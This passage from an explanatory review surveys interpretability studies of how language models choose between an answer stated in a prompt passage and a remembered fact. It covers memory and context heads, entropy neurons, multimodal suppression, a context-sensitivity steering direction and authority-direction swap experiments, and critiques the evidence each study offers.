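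The score of that head for the passage answer is

$$S_c = \mathbb{E}\big[(P(a_c) - P(a_m)) - (P'(a_c) - P'(a_m))\big]$$

where *a<sub>c</sub>* is the passage's answer, *a<sub>m</sub>* is the remembered one, and *P* and *P′* are the probabilities before and after the exchange. Fixing the other heads keeps them from reacting to the change, so the score reflects what this head contributes without their help.

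Jin and colleagues call attention heads that favor the remembered answer memory heads and those that favor the passage's answer context heads. On capital-city questions, removing context heads raised remembered answers from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, and removing memory heads raised passage answers from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. These figures are averages over eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters.

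Jin and colleagues conclude that these heads are universal, because the ones they found on capital cities also worked on other relations, but the effect was often much smaller. In GPT-2 XL, removing heads raised the share of remembered answers from 59.2 to 97.9 percent on capitals, while the same removals raised it only from 41.5 to 53.1 percent on a dataset about continents. They also warn that the heads may have other functions, and they did not measure what else the models lost without them.

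### Heads that change role

If a head always favors the same source, its effect should not depend on how the prompt presents the false answer. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* by removing heads from Gemma-2b under two kinds of conflict, one where a single sentence states the wrong capital and one where a coherent paragraph supports it.

The table shows how removing each head changed the probability of the two answers. These four heads had the largest effect on the passage's answer in the single-sentence prompts.

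| Layer and head | Passage answer, one sentence | Passage answer, paragraph | Remembered answer, one sentence | Remembered answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

When the passage was one false sentence, removing any of the four heads helped the passage's answer, so all four had been suppressing it. When the passage was a paragraph, removing either of the last two heads hurt the passage's answer, so those two had been promoting it. The labels "memory head" and "context head" therefore describe a head's effect on a certain kind of prompt, and both can apply to the same head.

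Removing several helpful heads together did not reliably increase the effect either. With a misleading paragraph, the unedited model assigned the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised this to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

Li and colleagues explain this with a theoretical network of two layers and one head per layer. The first head marks each word with the word before it. The second uses these marks to copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, but it also recalls stored facts. It gives the recalled fact when

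$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

*C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> set how much attention goes to the word to be copied and to the subject of the fact, and *C*<sub>3</sub> and *C*<sub>4</sub> set how strongly the head turns each into an answer. When copying dominates, both heads look like context heads. But once the experimenter removes the first head, the second can no longer copy and only recalls facts, so removing it too destroys the recall the experimenter wanted to strengthen.

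Li and colleagues address this by running the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of the chosen heads in the unedited network, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs to the same heads, so the correction no longer depends on how earlier edits have changed the later heads. Averaged over six kinds of fact, Gemma-2b gave the correct remembered answer to 0.2 percent of questions with a misleading paragraph. This rose to 73.4 percent with two runs, compared with 52.7 percent for the one-run version and 42.4 percent for Jin and colleagues' method. All six models that Li and colleagues tested had between 1.6 and 8 billion parameters.

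### Suppressing copying and recall

Individual neurons, as well as attention heads, may affect how a model uses the passage. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) studied entropy neurons, which are single units in the last feed-forward block. These neurons affect how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary, but have little effect on which words rank highest. Earlier work had suggested that they suppress copying from the prompt.

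In Phi-1.5, the researchers fixed 12 such neurons at their average activations and compared the result with the same edit on 100 random sets of 12 other neurons. The edit changed the source of the answer more often than almost any random set did, but the effect was small. Of the answers that had matched neither source, 2.5 percent changed to the passage's answer, compared with 0.3 percent for the random sets. Of the remembered answers, only 0.4 percent changed to the passage's answer, compared with 0.2 percent for the random sets.

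The effect on copying is real, but the effect on the conflict between passage and memory is very small, since 99.5 percent of the remembered answers stayed the same. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the overall effect was also closer to that of the random sets. Phi-1.5 therefore switched from a remembered answer to the passage's only in exceptional cases, such as Tighidet and colleagues' example in which its answer for the official language of Kentucky changed from "English" to "Japanese".

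Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found a much larger effect in models that accept both text and images. Their prompts contain a false written statement about a person, building or artwork, and then either name the subject or show a picture of it. Asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer 2.2 percent of the time when the prompt named the building and 83.0 percent when it showed a picture.

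Three edits at the positions of the name or picture suggest why:

- Removing feed-forward blocks in the early to middle layers reduced the preference for the remembered answer with pictures, but had less effect with names.
- Blocking attention to the false statement made the remembered answer much more probable with names, but only slightly more probable with pictures.
- Blocking that attention while restoring the feed-forward blocks' original outputs largely cancelled the increase with names.

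With names, attention to the passage appears to suppress recall by changing what the feed-forward blocks do. Paraselli and colleagues think the network takes longer to identify a picture, so the suppression comes too late. They ran these edits only on the smallest model of each family (7 to 12 billion parameters) and on the questions with the largest gaps. The larger Gemma-3-27B had almost no gap on the building questions, so the explanation may not apply to it.

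### A dial for context reliance

The experiments so far edited components of the network. An alternative is to look for a direction in the activations, a particular combination of the numbers in a vector, that determines which source the model follows. If *u* is a direction of length 1, the coordinate of an activation *h* along it is *u* · *h*. An exchange can replace this coordinate in a target prompt *t* with the one from a source prompt *s* and leave the rest of the activation unchanged:

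$$h_t' = h_t + (u \cdot h_s - u \cdot h_t)\,u$$

With two-number activations *h<sub>t</sub>* = (1, 5) and *h<sub>s</sub>* = (4, 2), and *u* = (1, 0), the result is (4, 5).

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, used pairs of prompts with the same question and the same false statement as context. One prompt said to ignore the context, and the other said to use only the context. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow both instructions, then swapped the attention updates at the final position between the two prompts. Swapping the updates from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The passage's answer became probable only after layer 24, so layers 12 to 16 seem to carry the instruction rather than the answer.

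They then searched layer 16 for the direction that best switched the answer when exchanged. To test it, they deleted the instruction and set the coordinate along that direction to 6 for an answer from the passage and −6 for an answer from memory. The model gave the correct answer for each setting on 83 percent of the questions, compared with 95 percent when it had the written instructions and no edit.

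The same direction worked in the version of Llama without this fine-tuning, which got 73 percent of the pairs right. The original base model scored 0 percent without examples in its prompt but did very well with ten. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B.

The dial worked better when the model could copy its answer from the passage than when it had to reason from it. For example, if the passage states that (5 + 1)/2 = 7, the model can copy the answer, but if it states that 5 + 1 = 8, the model must do another calculation. Minder and colleagues leave open how well the dial controls reasoning from the passage.

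### Readable, steerable and used

A direction like this can relate to the model's choice in three ways. Information is readable, or decodable, if someone can predict it from the activations. A direction is steerable if changing the activations along it changes the answer. The model uses the direction if differences along it in ordinary runs help determine the answer.

A network might encode that a statement is only a rumor without any later layer using that information. Even then, an experimenter could change the answer by adding a large amount along the direction that encodes it, because a change of that size might affect computations that normal variation never reaches. Minder and colleagues' settings of 6 and −6 are therefore good evidence of steering, but weaker evidence of what the model does without instructions about which source to follow.

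In their experiments for *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) kept a false claim fixed and varied only its stated authority. A high-authority prompt says that the grass is definitely purple, and a low-authority prompt mentions an unverified rumor that it is. The model then picks the color of the grass from twelve options.

To find an authority direction, they used prompts whose claims were true, so that the passage and the model's memory agreed. They averaged the activations for each level of authority and subtracted one average from the other. Because the answer was the same at both levels, the direction should not simply encode a choice between the passage and the model's memory.

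Adding this difference, multiplied by 4, at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B raised the rate at which the model followed low-authority claims from 14 to 76 percent. Subtracting it, multiplied by 3, lowered the rate for high-authority claims from 90 to 6 percent. Editing the model along this direction can therefore change its answer, but these edits are several times larger than the average difference between the two kinds of prompt.

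### Swapping the authority of a claim

To test whether the model uses the coordinate, Shih and colleagues swapped its naturally occurring values between matched prompts, so that the low-authority prompt received the value from its high-authority partner and vice versa. They made the swap at eight layers in each run because swapping at only one layer had a smaller effect. One likely reason is that later layers can use the words "unverified rumor" again and restore the original value.

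Let *p<sub>H</sub>* and *p<sub>L</sub>* be the rates at which the unedited model follows high- and low-authority claims, and let the arrows mark the rates after a swap. The result is

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

Gap closure adds the effects of both swaps but divides by the gap only once, so it would be 200 percent if each swap completely reversed the effect of authority. Qwen's 68 percent is therefore an average of about 34 percent per swap. If the two swaps had equal effects, they would raise the low-authority rate from an unedited 14 percent to about 40 percent and lower the high-authority rate from an unedited 90 percent to about 64 percent.

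| Model | Gap closure, both swaps | 95% interval | Average per swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 61–75% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 48–64% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 25–37% | 15% |

The paper's abstract reports that the swaps reproduced 30 to 68 percent of the shift in source choice, which makes the effect of a typical swap sound twice as large as it was. The results are still direct evidence that the unedited models use the coordinate, because every inserted value came from an ordinary run, but they leave most of the effect of authority unexplained.

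Swaps along random directions had almost no effect. A harder control used directions built from differences between real activations, with the authority component removed. In Qwen, the average effect of an authority swap was about seven times that of the strongest such control, based on the separate values in the appendix. The paper also gives this ratio as 18. In Llama and OLMo, the ratios were 2.9 and 2.2. Compared with another set of controls, matched to the overall spread of the activations, the authority direction was only 1.2 times as effective in Llama. The evidence that authority itself makes the difference is therefore much stronger for Qwen than for the other two models.

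Shih and colleagues also tried to explain more of the gap in Qwen by exchanging up to four coordinates at each layer. On questions about new subjects, the average effect per swap rose from 33 percent with one coordinate to 69 percent with two and 84 percent with four. But the added directions failed the tests for being specific to authority. When the researchers rebuilt the directions from shuffled authority labels, two coordinates did at least as well as the real ones in all 99 attempts, and four did so in 66. The added coordinates affect the answer, but they may carry something other than authority that varies between these prompts.

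### Transfer to another task

Within the color task, authority directions transferred well between different signs of authority, such as the wording of a claim, the credibility of its source and the evidence it cites. To test whether directions learned from colors also apply to other facts, Shih and colleagues asked Qwen what objects are made of.

On the materials questions, swaps along the direction learned from materials closed 57 percent of the gap, counting both swaps. Swaps along the direction learned from colors closed 9 percent, even though the exchanged values still came from prompts about materials. The strongest control closed 4 percent. In the reverse test, the material direction closed 21 percent of the gap on color questions, compared with 74 percent for the color direction. Some of the effect transfers between tasks, but each task depends mostly on its own direction.

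The values transferred much better. Inserting values from color prompts while keeping the material direction closed 68 percent of the gap. Breaking the match between values and authority levels reduced this to 8 percent.

This is limited evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism. Replacing the individual values with a single average for each authority level worked about as well, whether the averages came from color prompts (70 percent) or material prompts (77 percent). A typical high or low value is therefore enough for the swaps to work. The two tasks could have similar ranges of values along different directions without sharing anything more specific.

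The last experiment found the authority direction in one set of facts, about either states or countries, and tested it on the other. The direction separated high- from low-authority prompts almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.995 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet swapping the coordinate along it at a single layer did very little. The largest effect at any of Qwen's 28 layers was 1.4 percentage points for one transfer and 3.8 for the other, while authority itself changed the models' choices by 45 to 49 points.

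Authority directions may still have a role in such questions despite this result. The test combined a borrowed direction with a single-layer exchange, and either could explain the small effect. Shih and colleagues did not try repeated exchanges on these facts.

Adding redundant text to the prompts separates what the model reads from what it uses, without a swap. The extra sentences stated that each entity was itself and told the model to output each candidate answer unchanged. They did not alter the facts or the correct answers, but they reduced the effect of authority on the model's choices from 45 to 12 points for countries and from 49 to 7 points for states. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect. The activations still distinguished high-authority claims from low-authority ones, but the distinction had much less influence on the answer.
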